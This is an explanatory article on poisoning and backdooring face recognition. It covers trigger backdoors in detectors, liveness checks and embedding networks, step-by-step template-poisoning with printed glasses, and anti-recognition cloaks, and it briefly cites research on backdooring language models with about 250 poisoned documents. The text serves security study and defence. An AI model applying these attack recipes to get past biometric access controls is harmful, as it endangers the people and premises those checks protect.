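The geometry helps explain this. Suppose the embeddings of $k$ people have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as embeddings of unrelated people roughly are. If a master face $v$, also of length 1, has similarity of at least $\tau$ to each of them, then

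$$k\tau^2\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v\cdot e_i)^2\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le\frac{1}{\tau^2}.$$

At a threshold of 0.3, one face could match at most 11 people whose embeddings are at right angles to each other. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, so a master face could match more people where embeddings are crowded together. But a good recogniser spreads people's embeddings out, and a network that leaves many of them close together will confuse those people even without a trigger.

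Shuffling the names unexpectedly made triggered faces match each other, but not ordinary faces. When both faces carried the trigger, as in the insider attack, 95.5% to 100% of pairs matched. The network probably could not connect the triggered faces with any one person, so it gave them all about the same embedding. The effect was fragile, and only 2.4% of pairs with the noise patch matched in a complete recognition system using MobileFaceNet.

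### From the camera to a match

Most earlier experiments tested one network alone. In a deployed system, the trigger also has to get past face detection, alignment and the liveness check. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks into 20 pipelines, and tested them in 15 attack scenarios. They poisoned only one network at a time. The test set contained 2,048 photographs of live faces and 2,048 of printed or replayed ones, from the same 256 people.

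They measured a survival rate, which is the product of the success rates at each stage:

$$\text{survival rate}=P(\text{detected})\times P(\text{passed as live})\times P(\text{matched})$$

Each stage counts only the faces that got through the previous one, and the last factor counts pairs in which both faces got through. For the stripes and a poisoned MobileFaceNet, this gives

$$0.942\times0.794\times0.953=0.713,$$

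or 71.3%. The noise patch did about as well at the matching stage but survived only 19.8% of the time, because the liveness check rejected most of the faces that carried it. The table gives results for one pipeline, consisting of a MobileNetV1 detector, the AENet liveness check and MobileFaceNet.

| Poisoned network | Trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
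| Embedding network | Noise patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Embedding network | Stripes | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Stripes | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Detector, wrong landmarks | Stripes | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, invented faces | Stripes | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| None | FIBA pattern | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

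The survival rate assumes that the insider has already enrolled. If the insider gets only one attempt, their face has to pass detection and the liveness check as well. The chance that both people succeed is then about $(0.942\times0.794)^2\times0.953$, or 53%, for the stripes and 4% for the patch. An insider who can keep trying until enrolment works avoids most of this reduction.

The high figures for the stripes are hard to interpret because the stripes also fool clean networks. When Le Roux and colleagues poisoned only the liveness check, the clean embedding network still matched 89.6% of the striped pairs. Combining that figure with the detection and liveness rates of the unpoisoned networks gives a survival rate of about 67% without any poisoning, compared with 71.3% for the poisoned embedding network. The estimate is rough because the 89.6% comes from printed and replayed faces and the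 other rates from live ones, but it suggests that the stripes themselves account for most of the 71.3%.

The noise patch is better evidence of a planted backdoor, because 97.8% of pairs matched with mislabelled poison but only 4.1% matched with correctly labelled poison, which failed to plant the backdoor. Even 4.1% is a high match rate for pairs of different people, so the threshold was probably much looser than the one false match in 10,000 that an operator might choose. A stricter threshold could lower the attack's success rate.

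Results also varied with the embedding network. With another design, IRSE50, the poisoned network matched 48.0% of striped pairs, and the survival rate was 35.9%.

Some systems add a quality check that rejects blurred or badly posed photographs. In a small test, one such check let through 90.3% of faces with the patch and 70.2% of those with stripes. The patch's survival rate was 51.3% in that test, compared with 19.8% in the earlier one. The quality check can't explain the increase. Even if it removed only faces that the liveness check would have rejected, the share passed as live would rise from 20.5% to at most 23%, but the reported share was 59.4%. The two tests must have differed in some other way, so comparing them doesn't show whether a quality check helps.

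### Poisoned detectors and liveness checks

The highest survival rate in the table, 93.4%, came from poisoning the detector and leaving the embedding network clean. Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on faces in the detector's training set and rotated their landmark coordinates by 30 degrees. The detector still found faces with the trigger but marked their eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. The alignment step then turned the faces to the wrong angle, so the later networks received pictures unlike those in their training data. Pairs of these badly aligned faces often matched, although the stripes presumably contributed too. With a noise-free blue square as the trigger, the survival rate was only about 29%.

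A second attack trains the detector to report a face where there is only a pattern. The rest of the system then processes the pattern as if it were someone's face. The researchers printed such patterns on white paper and held them up to a camera. When the insider and the attacker used the same pattern, the survival rate was above 95%. A guard at an enrolment desk would presumably reject a sheet of paper, so the attack seems better suited to unattended enrolment, for example on a phone. The misalignment attack was less reliable on camera, where the landmarks flickered between the right and wrong positions.

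A poisoned liveness check lets an impostor use a photograph or video of someone else. Le Roux and colleagues added triggers to printed and replayed faces and relabeled them from "spoof" to "live", at a poison rate of 10%. In tests of the liveness check alone, at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger passed. One calculated pattern succeeded 100% of the time in that test but survived only 0.2% of the time in the full pipeline, probably because alignment damaged it. The researchers warn that they used simple two-class liveness detectors because the best industry datasets and methods are private.

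*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack that leaves the training labels correct. The attacker chooses one picture of a face shown on a screen and uses a neural network to hide its features in photographs of live people. The altered photographs look almost the same as the originals and keep the label "live". A liveness check trained on them may also accept the chosen screen picture as live.

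On the SiW dataset, the attack reached a 100% success rate against two liveness detectors, at injection rates of 50% and 60%. Iwamatsu and colleagues describe overall accuracy as almost unchanged, but one detector's average error rose from 12.68% to 19.06%, while the other's fell slightly. On the second dataset, OULU-NPU, the best success rates they list were 43.33% at an injection rate of 80%, and 40% at a rate of 60% with a rival method of making the poison. An attacker who can replace at least half of the images nearly controls the dataset, so the attack is much less practical than its success on SiW suggests.

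### A sticky note in front of a camera

Stripes blended over a whole face are hard to wear, so Le Roux and colleagues also tried a beige sticky note. They photographed the note 20 times at different angles, cut it out of the photographs, and pasted the cut-outs onto training faces. In digital tests, the poisoned MobileFaceNet matched 100% of pairs with the trigger.

The physical test used photographs of ten people holding a note, taken in nine sessions over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs per day. The survival rate was about 70% for photographs from the same day but only about 20% for photographs from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changed conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to most doors, because the insider would normally enrol well before an accomplice arrives. Trying again might help the accomplice, unless the problem is the stored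 photograph, which stays the same on every attempt.

The attack also failed if the person's hand covered two or more sides of the note, if the note had a large circle drawn on it, or if squeezing the note made its lighting uneven. The network apparently relied on clean edges and a large beige area. The test shows that a physical backdoor can work in a complete embedding system, but it used only ten people and one kind of note, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere.

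### Whether the count or the share matters

Five percent of MS1MV2's 5.8 million images is about 290,000 photographs. Filing that many under one name would be absurdly conspicuous, since the average person in the dataset has about 68. Le Roux and colleagues therefore lowered the poison rate, using the noise patch on MobileFaceNet:

| Poison rate | Approximate poison count | Poisoned images per batch, on average | Attack success rate across seven test sets |
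| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 290,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 1.0 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 0.51 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.10 | 0.4–4.2% |

Here, the network processes a batch of 1,024 images before each change to its weights. If the poisoned images are spread at random, about 40% of batches contain at least one at a poison rate of 0.0005, but only about 10% do at 0.0001. Le Roux and colleagues think that at the lower rate the network forgets the trigger between poisoned batches and never learns it. If so, a lower poison rate could work when the developer uses larger batches. They didn't vary the batch size, so this remains a hypothesis.

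Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that a poisoning rate of 0.0001 is not a general limit. Their attack with 57 pairs of glasses worked at about that rate, with a tenth as many poisoned images as in the failed test. But their classifier kept its last layer. It also had far fewer people to distinguish, so the target's name appeared much more often in training.

Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the training data. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of its data. One hundred documents did not reliably plant a backdoor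 in any of the models.

This may be compatible with the result for faces. The language-model researchers kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as they increased the amount of clean data. Le Roux and colleagues kept the dataset the same size and reduced the number of poisoned images, so the number and the share fell together. The embedding network may need either a certain number of poisoned images, somewhere between 580 and 2,900 whatever the size of the dataset, or a certain share. Poisoned documents and photographs also aren't equivalent units, because a document can teach a language model many words in a row, while a photograph supplies one wrong name. The backdoors had different goals too. The language-model backdoor only had to make the model produce gibberish, but the face backdoor has to bring different people's embeddings close together.

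To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the same 2,900 poisoned images into face datasets of one million and 40 million photographs, and repeat the test with different batch sizes. If the number of poisoned images is what matters, collecting more clean photographs won't protect a developer.

A total of 2,900 photographs under one name is more than 40 times the average number per person. Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many identities and limiting the number of images of each. They also propose Early Identity Pruning, which removes the identities that the network learns fastest. With a limit of 200 images, one name could hold at most 0.003% of MS1MV2, well below the poison rate at which their attack failed. An attacker could get around the limit by spreading triggered images over many names, as in the shuffled-name experiment. This approach worked against the embedding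 network alone at a poison rate of 5%, but with the noise patch it almost completely failed in the full pipeline.

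## Poisoning enrolled faces through template updates

Some recognition systems can be poisoned after installation because they keep learning from their users. Unlike the attacks described so far, this doesn't require tampering with the network or the images that train it. When one of these systems accepts a login, it adds the new image to that user's template to keep up with ageing, a new beard or different glasses. The image becomes a training example labelled with whatever identity the visitor claimed. An impostor who is accepted once therefore adds a mislabelled image to the victim's template, and nobody checks it.

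The attack doesn't change the embedding network, so it affects only one person's template. But the attacker doesn't need access to a training dataset or a supplier. Unlike the insider who enrols wearing a trigger, the template's owner doesn't know about the attack.

### How a template drifts

Suppose the template $c$ is the average of $n$ embeddings. When the system accepts a new embedding $x$, it updates the template by

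$$c'=c+\frac{x-c}{n}.$$

Under a finite-window policy, $n$ stays fixed, so old images gradually lose their influence. Under an infinite-window policy, $n$ grows by one before each update, so the template is the plain average of all images accepted so far, and each new image gets less weight when it is added than the previous one did.

Suppose the office door accepts any face within a distance of 1 from employee 117's template and keeps $n$ fixed at 5. An attacker's face is 3 away. He alters his appearance so that his embedding falls on the straight line between her template and his unaltered face, exactly 1 from the template. The door accepts him, and the template moves a fifth of the way towards the sample, or 0.2. He repeats this from the template's new position. After ten samples the template has moved 2 and his unaltered face is 1 away, so the door accepts it. With an infinite window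 that starts at five images, the steps shrink to 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on, so he needs 36 samples.

The employee would probably notice. After six samples the template is 1.2 away from her face, so the door rejects her before it accepts him. A single averaged template can accept both of them only if their faces are at most two acceptance radii apart.

Her own logins also move the template back toward her face. If she logs in once after each of his samples, the template never gets more than 1 away from her face and the attack stalls. If he adds two samples for each of her logins, the template is out of her range after eight of them. The door then rejects her, so she can no longer move the template back.

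### The first attacks on adaptive templates

In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) tested this attack on a face verification system that updated its own templates. They photographed 40 people 60 times each with a webcam and used ten images of each person to make that person's template. The system used principal component analysis, an older method that describes a face by how strongly it shows each of a few typical patterns of variation. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the system, including the victim's template and thresholds, and would hold printed fake faces up to the camera.

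They adapted an earlier analysis of online anomaly detection to find the smallest number of samples that could replace the victim's template with the attacker's face. If $D$ is the distance between the two and $r$ is the largest distance at which the system accepts an update, the number is at least

$$\frac{nD}{r}\ \text{ (finite window)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\,\big(e^{D/r}-1\big)\ \text{ (infinite window)}.$$

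For the office door, that gives 15 and 96. The finite window adapts better to a changing face but is much easier to poison.

Biggio and colleagues simulated all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. With the finite window, most attacks replaced the template completely within 10 to 20 samples. The attacker's chance of passing without a fake face rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after five samples, and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. After five samples the system rejected victims barely more often than before, but after ten it rejected most of them much more often. The infinite window slowed the attack considerably, though the attacker's chances still rose noticeably within a few samples. Under both policies, starting with five enrolled images instead of ten halved the number of samples the attacker needed.

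Even before the attack, the recogniser in this experiment accepted several genuine users less than half the time. The researchers had also set the update threshold so strictly that most people's genuine images never triggered an update, so the feature did little for genuine users but was useful to an attacker who knew the exact threshold. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), reports that the attack also works with several templates per person, other matching methods and a less well-informed attacker.

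In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues attacked a support vector machine that used modern embeddings from FaceNet. They undermined it with a single crafted image, but their attacker could put that image directly into the training data.

### Glasses that change a little at each login

In *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic object that an attacker who can get a printed face past the liveness check could print the victim's photograph and log in. Their attacker therefore shows the camera his own live face while wearing glasses with a printed colour pattern. He knows the embedding network, the matching rule and the thresholds, but not the template or the images used to create it. He has one photograph of the victim, perhaps from social media. He also wants as few rejected attempts as possible, since a run of them could raise suspicion or lock him out.

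He first designs a series of glasses that gradually take his embedding from his own face to the victim's:

1. He starts with randomly coloured frames and adjusts the colours until his embedding with the glasses is close to his embedding without them.
2. He then adjusts the colours in small steps so that the embedding moves towards the victim's photograph, and saves every intermediate version.
3. He picks the version that the system should just about accept, prints it and logs in as the victim.
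4. If the system rejects him, he tries a version closer to the victim. If it accepts him, the image joins the template, and he goes back to step 3.
5. He stops when the system accepts at least half of his photographs without glasses.

In steps 1 and 2 he minimises

$$\sum_i d_i\,\big\|f(x_i\oplus\delta)-f(y)\big\|+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+V(\delta).$$

Here $x_i\oplus\delta$ is the $i$th photograph of the attacker with the glasses $\delta$ pasted on, $f$ is the embedding network, and $f(y)$ is the target embedding. The weight $d_i$ is larger for photographs whose distance from the target differs more from the average, so that one pair of glasses works about equally well in all of them. $\mathrm{NPS}$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $V$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

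In step 3, the attacker has to guess where the acceptance boundary lies. Networks tend to space people fairly evenly, so he can practise on other people whose photographs he has and see how far the glasses usually need to shift a face to cross the boundary. Ten practice pairs were enough for a good estimate. The system accepted the glasses chosen this way about 80% of the time.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs from VGGFace2, with ten enrolled images per victim and an infinite window. They compared three matching rules. The centroid rule measures the distance to the average of the stored images, the nearest-image rule (which the paper calls "maximum") measures the distance to the closest one, and the third rule uses a support vector machine trained on them. The table shows the share of pairs for which the attack had succeeded after one, three and ten injection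 attempts.

| Network | Centroid | Nearest image | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet | 1%, 9%, 77% | 40%, 93%, 95% | 6%, 35%, 81% |
| VGG16 | 4%, 19%, 85% | 61%, 98%, 100% | 9%, 42%, 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 2%, 20%, 97% | 38%, 95%, 96% | 9%, 54%, 87% |

The nearest-image rule did so badly because the other stored images don't dilute a poisoned one. At the office door, the attacker could plant one image at a distance of 1 and a second at 2, which would put his own face within range of the second, so he would need two samples instead of ten. Giving more weight to recent images helps a system follow a changing face, but it also made the centroid rule easier to attack. The attack's success rate after three attempts rose from 9% to 55% on FaceNet and from 20% to 86% on ResNet-50.

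The genuine users' error rates hardly changed, whereas in earlier work by Biggio's group the system rejected more than 40% of the victim's own attempts after five poisoned samples and over 90% after ten. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of enrolled images, ten instead of five, and to the infinite window, which never discards the victim's own images. The short distance between attacker and victim probably helps too. If FaceNet's embeddings have length 1, two unrelated people are about 1.41 apart, only about one and a half times the centroid rule's acceptance radius of 0.959, which is close enough for one template to accept both people.

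These success rates would probably be lower on a real door or phone. The researchers pasted the glasses on digitally, and they acknowledge that poisoning needs finer control over the embedding than passing as someone once. They also set each threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, at 0.9% to 3.0%. *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, requires vendors seeking basic-level certification to attest to a false accept rate of at most one in 10,000. A stricter threshold shrinks the radius, so the attacker would need more samples, and each pair of glasses would have to imitate the victim more closely.

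The attack also depends heavily on knowing the network. When the attacker designed the glasses on one network and used them against another, success after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. The attack usually failed because the system never accepted the glasses. Even between FaceNets trained on different photographs, success rates were only 9% to 27%, depending on the direction of transfer and the matching rule.

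### Comparing the direction of updates

Poisoned images have to pull the template towards one particular face, so they all lie in roughly the same direction from it. Lovisotto and colleagues' defence looks for this. For each update $x_i$ it computes the difference from the current centroid, $\Delta_i=c-x_i$, and then compares consecutive updates:

$$\cos\theta_{i+1}=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_{i+1}\|}$$

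The attacker's samples at the office door all lie on one line, so the cosine is 1. Random variation between genuine images would give a cosine near zero. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious images from the template.

Genuine changes can also have a consistent direction. A user who grows a beard looks different in the same way every morning, and template updates exist to follow such changes. The researchers therefore tested the defence on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates, grouped by what the images had in common. The table gives equal error rates, at which the share of poisoned pairs that the defence misses equals the share of legitimate pairs that it wrongly flags.

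| What the legitimate images share | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age within three years | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Similar pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All of these together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

On FaceNet, the system would wrongly flag about one in 13 pairs of legitimate updates, and about one in seven when the user wears glasses. This seems tolerable because the user loses only the update and can still log in. However, people who have just started wearing glasses would lose the most updates, and they are the users who most need them.

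With the threshold set on all the legitimate updates together, the defence caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, when the system was still accepting under 6% of the attacker's photographs without glasses. That detection rate is higher than the 7.7% of missed pairs would suggest, so the first two poisoned images presumably point in more similar directions than later ones do.

I'd be careful with the 99% for two reasons.

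The defence needs two updates to compare, but under the nearest-image rule the attack had already succeeded for 38% to 61% of pairs after the first update. The attacker's next login would be a second update in the same direction and might expose him, but he would already have gained access once. The test sequences also contained only poisoned images. On a phone that its owner unlocks dozens of times a day, genuine images would usually come between two poisoned ones, and a check on consecutive updates could miss both.

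### Simpler controls

A system that never updates its templates automatically is immune to this attack, but it falsely rejects people more often as their faces change, until they enrol again. At an office, a guard can check an employee's identity before the system takes new photographs. A personal device can require a PIN or password before re-enrolment. An attacker who knows the PIN could still enrol his own face, but he could already unlock the device with the PIN.

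Another option is to keep the original template as an anchor and refuse any update that takes the current one too far from it. If the template can drift at most $R$, an attacker at distance $D$ stays out as long as

$$R+r<D,$$

where $r$ is the acceptance radius. At the office door, $D$ is 3 and $r$ is 1, so any limit below 2 works. With the FaceNet figures, $D$ is about 1.41 and $r$ is 0.959, which leaves a drift of less than 0.45, under half the acceptance radius. It would not be enough to require that each new image still match the original enrolment, since that allows a drift of up to 0.959.

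An earlier proposal by Biggio and colleagues similarly restores the previous template when a run of updates quickly moves it outside a set sphere. Lovisotto and colleagues object that images of one person with a moustache can form a cluster separate from the rest of the template, so a tight sphere would also block legitimate updates. An anchor probably suits an office better than a phone, because staff can come in and enrol again when their appearance changes.

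A system can also require a closer match for an update than for a login. Halving the update radius at the office door would double the number of samples the attacker needs, from 10 to 20. But a very strict update threshold can stop genuine updates almost entirely, as the 2012 experiment showed.

### Which products update templates

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways Face ID updates its stored face data. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new face data, if its quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches. After a near miss, it takes another capture and adds the result if the user enters the passcode straight away. It also discards this data after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user's face stops matching it. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025), a notice dated December, confirms that the stored data still changes with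 use, including after successful logins.

Lovisotto and colleagues say their "infinite window" update method is similar to Face ID's, but theirs keeps every accepted image permanently, while Face ID's temporary images expire. Expiry should make a slow attack harder, unless a temporary image can help the next one get accepted before it expires. Apple also developed Face ID's matching networks with infrared and depth images, so colours designed to fool an ordinary camera may not work on them. The researchers didn't test Face ID or any other commercial product.

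Apple's 2017 *FaceID Security Guide* says a phone asks for the passcode after five failed matches. This limit would rarely stop an attacker whose glasses work 80% of the time. It would more often stop an attacker who doesn't know the network, since most of his glasses are never accepted.

Google's Pixel 7 and later phones also update the face model over time with images from everyday use, according to the help page *Unlock your Pixel device with your face*. Pocket-lint reported the same feature when it arrived on the Pixel 4, which "occasionally" used unlock images to improve its model. A Pixel owner who suspects tampering can delete the face model and enrol again.

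Users of Microsoft's Windows Hello can start a template update themselves. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips*, choosing "Improve recognition" and scanning the face again adds another template, while removing the old scan first keeps only the new one. Lovisotto and colleagues cite Windows Hello as an example of supervised updating because it asked for the PIN or password before changing the template.

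None of these documents gives the update threshold or the number of matches after which new data expires, so an outsider can't work out how many samples an attack would take. Certification doesn't help either, because the FIDO Alliance measures false accept rates with impostors who make no effort to look like anyone else. According to its own rules, this figure gives no information about a dedicated attack.

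## Poisoning one's own photographs to avoid recognition

A face search company makes templates of people who never enrolled by copying named photographs from social media and computing their embeddings. It then compares later pictures, such as a frame from a street camera, with those templates. Someone who objects can't access the company's database, but can alter their own photographs before posting them. The altered photographs look normal to friends and still carry the right name, so the poison is correctly labelled. It is meant to make the system match later, unaltered pictures of the person to nobody, or to somebody else. Researchers measure success by the protection rate, the share of those unaltered pictures that the system fails to recognise.

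### Moving the embedding

Fawkes is a free program from the University of Chicago. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call its alterations cloaks. For each photograph $x$, the program looks for a small change $\delta$ that moves the embedding close to that of another person's photograph, $x_T$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x_T)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

Here $f$ is an embedding network and $\rho$ limits the visible difference. This is nearly the same calculation as feature collision, but it doesn't matter who the other person is. Fawkes takes several people at random from a public dataset and picks the one whose average embedding is farthest from the embeddings of the user's photographs.

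Suppose new pictures of Alice normally land within 0.8 of her posted ones, and cloaking moves the posted ones 1.3 away. If the company's database contains thousands of people, somebody else's photograph is probably closer to a new picture of Alice than her own cloaked ones are, so the search returns that person. In a very small database, Alice's cloaked photographs may still be the nearest. When Shan and colleagues varied the number of people a recogniser had to distinguish, the protection rate was 68% with two people and over 99% with more than six.

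Those tests used the same network to make the cloaks and to recognise the faces. Cloaks made with one network moved the embedding much less on another. When the researchers instead made cloaks with networks trained to ignore small changes, the protection rate was at least 95% on every network they tried. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, then tested each service with 32 uncloaked ones. With the improved cloaks, none of the services recognised the co-author in any of the test photographs.

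LowKey, a web tool, drops the second person and simply pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it started. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, do this on four networks at once, so that the change is more likely to work on a fifth. Apart from scaling, they maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big(\|f_i(x)-f_i(x')\|_2^2+\|f_i(x)-f_i(G(x'))\|_2^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x'),$$

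where $x'$ is the altered photograph, $G$ blurs it slightly, and LPIPS measures how different the two pictures look. The blur term forces the change into smooth patterns that survive if the company filters out fine noise. Each network sees the face only after detection and alignment, as it would in a real system.

Cherepanova and colleagues altered the stored photographs of 100 people from FaceScrub, then searched for those people using new pictures. The Amazon test also included a million photographs of other people. The table shows how often each service found the right person.

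| Search | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, first 50 results | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes column is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores that Shan and colleagues reported. Cherepanova and colleagues were presenting a rival tool, but they ran the Fawkes code at its strongest setting, and a test on 100 people is much better evidence than a test on one. Fawkes made almost no difference in the row for 50 results, which matters most for police searches because an officer looks through a list of candidates.

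Amazon's service apparently doesn't train on the photographs its customers upload. Against a system like that, both tools poison the stored templates but don't change the network.

### Photographs with nothing left to learn

A company may also train its network on the photographs it collects. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, try to make photographs useless for this. They add noise that makes the correct name easy to predict without looking at the face:

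$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le 8}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Both minimisations lower the same loss. The researchers train a network $F$ for a few steps, adjust the noise $\delta_i$ to reduce the loss further, and repeat until the network makes almost no errors. No colour value changes by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. A network learns little more from a photograph once it confidently predicts the right name, so if the noise alone is enough to predict the name, the network tends to learn little about the face. The noise works rather like the purple sunglasses in Chen and colleagues' backdoor, except that it is absent when a camera later captures the person's face.

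Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested how simple this cue is. They trained a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier, to predict the labels of CIFAR-10 images from the noise alone. It got every label right, but only 49.9% on the images themselves. They then generated clustered random patterns, one cluster per label, without using any images. These patterns worked about as well as Huang and colleagues' noise and took under three seconds to make for the whole dataset, compared with nearly an hour for that noise.

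Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, use a different kind of noise. They alter each photograph of Alice so that an existing network mistakes her for a specific other person, but keep her name as the label. A network trained on these photographs learns to associate the other person's features with Alice's name.

All three groups tested their methods on CASIA-WebFace, which has about half a million photographs of 10,575 people and is much smaller than WebFace260M. In each test, 50 of those people had protected photographs. Huang's and Yu's groups trained the same type of network to name the person in each photograph, using 80% of the photographs for training and the rest, unaltered, for testing.

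| Noise | What the researchers needed to make it | Accuracy on the 50 protected people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | A network and photographs of 100 other people | 16% |
| Yu and colleagues | Random numbers | 13.6% |
| Fowl and colleagues | A network already trained on CASIA-WebFace | 8% |

Accuracy on everyone else was 86% in Huang and colleagues' test and over 80% in Yu and colleagues' test. The 8% figure is probably partly due to the network used to make the noise, which may well have been trained on clean photographs of the same 50 people.

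These are closed-set results, and the protection largely disappears when the system compares embeddings. When Huang and colleagues used their trained network to decide whether two ordinary photographs showed the same person, it still did well for the 50 protected people, though less well than for the others. Training on the other 10,525 people had given it a general ability to tell faces apart, which also worked on faces it had not learned to name. Verification broke down only when the researchers added noise to everyone's photographs, which no individual could do to a company's training data. The chance that a same-person pair scored higher than a different-person pair then fell from 99.75% to 53%, close to guessing.

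### Later recognisers and old cloaks

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr tested whether Fawkes and LowKey still work when the company improves its recogniser. They used photographs of 530 celebrities from FaceScrub. In each run, they altered all of one celebrity's photographs that the company would scrape, and the system identified new pictures by finding the nearest stored embedding. They averaged the results over 20 runs, each with a different celebrity.

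The tools worked fairly well against an ordinary network trained on CASIA-WebFace. The system failed on 55% to 77% of protected users' pictures, compared with 8% of unprotected users' pictures.

The researchers then played a company that knows about the tools. Anyone can download Fawkes or upload pictures to LowKey, so the company can make its own training examples:

1. Collect ordinary photographs of some other people. The researchers used 265 of the celebrities.
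2. Run many of these photographs through the tools.
3. Train the network to give the original and the altered photographs the same name.
4. Discard the last layer and use the resulting embeddings for everyone.

The network learned to ignore the alterations, including on faces it had not trained on. Its error rate for protected users was no higher than for the average user, and the tools also failed against it on a second dataset, PubFig. Resisting these alterations is easier than resisting evasion attacks in general, because the alterations in a photograph that has already been scraped can't be adapted to the new network.

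A company can also detect altered photographs and discard them, keeping any clean ones. The researchers trained a small network on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the pictures altered by LowKey or by Fawkes at its strongest setting, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures caught LowKey ones just as well, but one trained only on LowKey pictures caught 43.9% of the Fawkes ones. The police could also use such a detector to pick out people who are trying to hide, so a failed cloak may leave someone worse off than an unaltered photograph would.

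In the remaining experiments, the company is unaware of these tools and installs better recognisers as they appear. The first public version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on the network it was designed against. An updated version from April 2021 raised the error rate to 100% on its new target network and worked on several older ones, but failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month before the update. Switching to the new version didn't protect users whose older photographs had the old cloak. When half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half the new one, the error rate on the new target network was 6%.

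LowKey did better and still worked against MagFace. It failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions. That recogniser identified 92% of ordinary pictures and 84% of LowKey users' pictures, so LowKey roughly doubled the error rate, to 16%.

The CLIP result is a little less realistic than the MagFace one. Training CLIP on faces removed most of its resistance to LowKey, and the researchers restored that resistance by averaging the weights of the original and retrained networks. A company that knew nothing about LowKey might have stopped after retraining, since the retrained network was already more than 95% accurate.

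The company can use a more robust recogniser without losing accuracy on everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used the robust network only when MagFace found no close match, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the robust network's resistance to the tools.

### Why the company moves last

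The experiments support a more general argument about the order of events:

1. A user alters a photograph and posts it. The company copies it, and the user can no longer change that copy.
2. The company chooses its recogniser afterwards, and can choose again whenever a better one appears.
3. Faces change slowly. A recogniser with photographs of someone at 20 can still reliably identify them at 30.
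4. Once one recogniser can read the old photographs, the company can rely on those and ignore newer, better protected ones.
5. The alteration must therefore defeat every recogniser the company might use for as long as the person looks roughly the same.

Someone who fools a camera with patterned glasses can change the glasses after the company has chosen its recogniser. People who post cloaked photographs lack this advantage, because the company can switch to a newer recogniser after collecting them, so even a small chance of failure each year adds up. If each year's new recognisers had a 20% chance of defeating a cloak, independently of earlier years, the cloak would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

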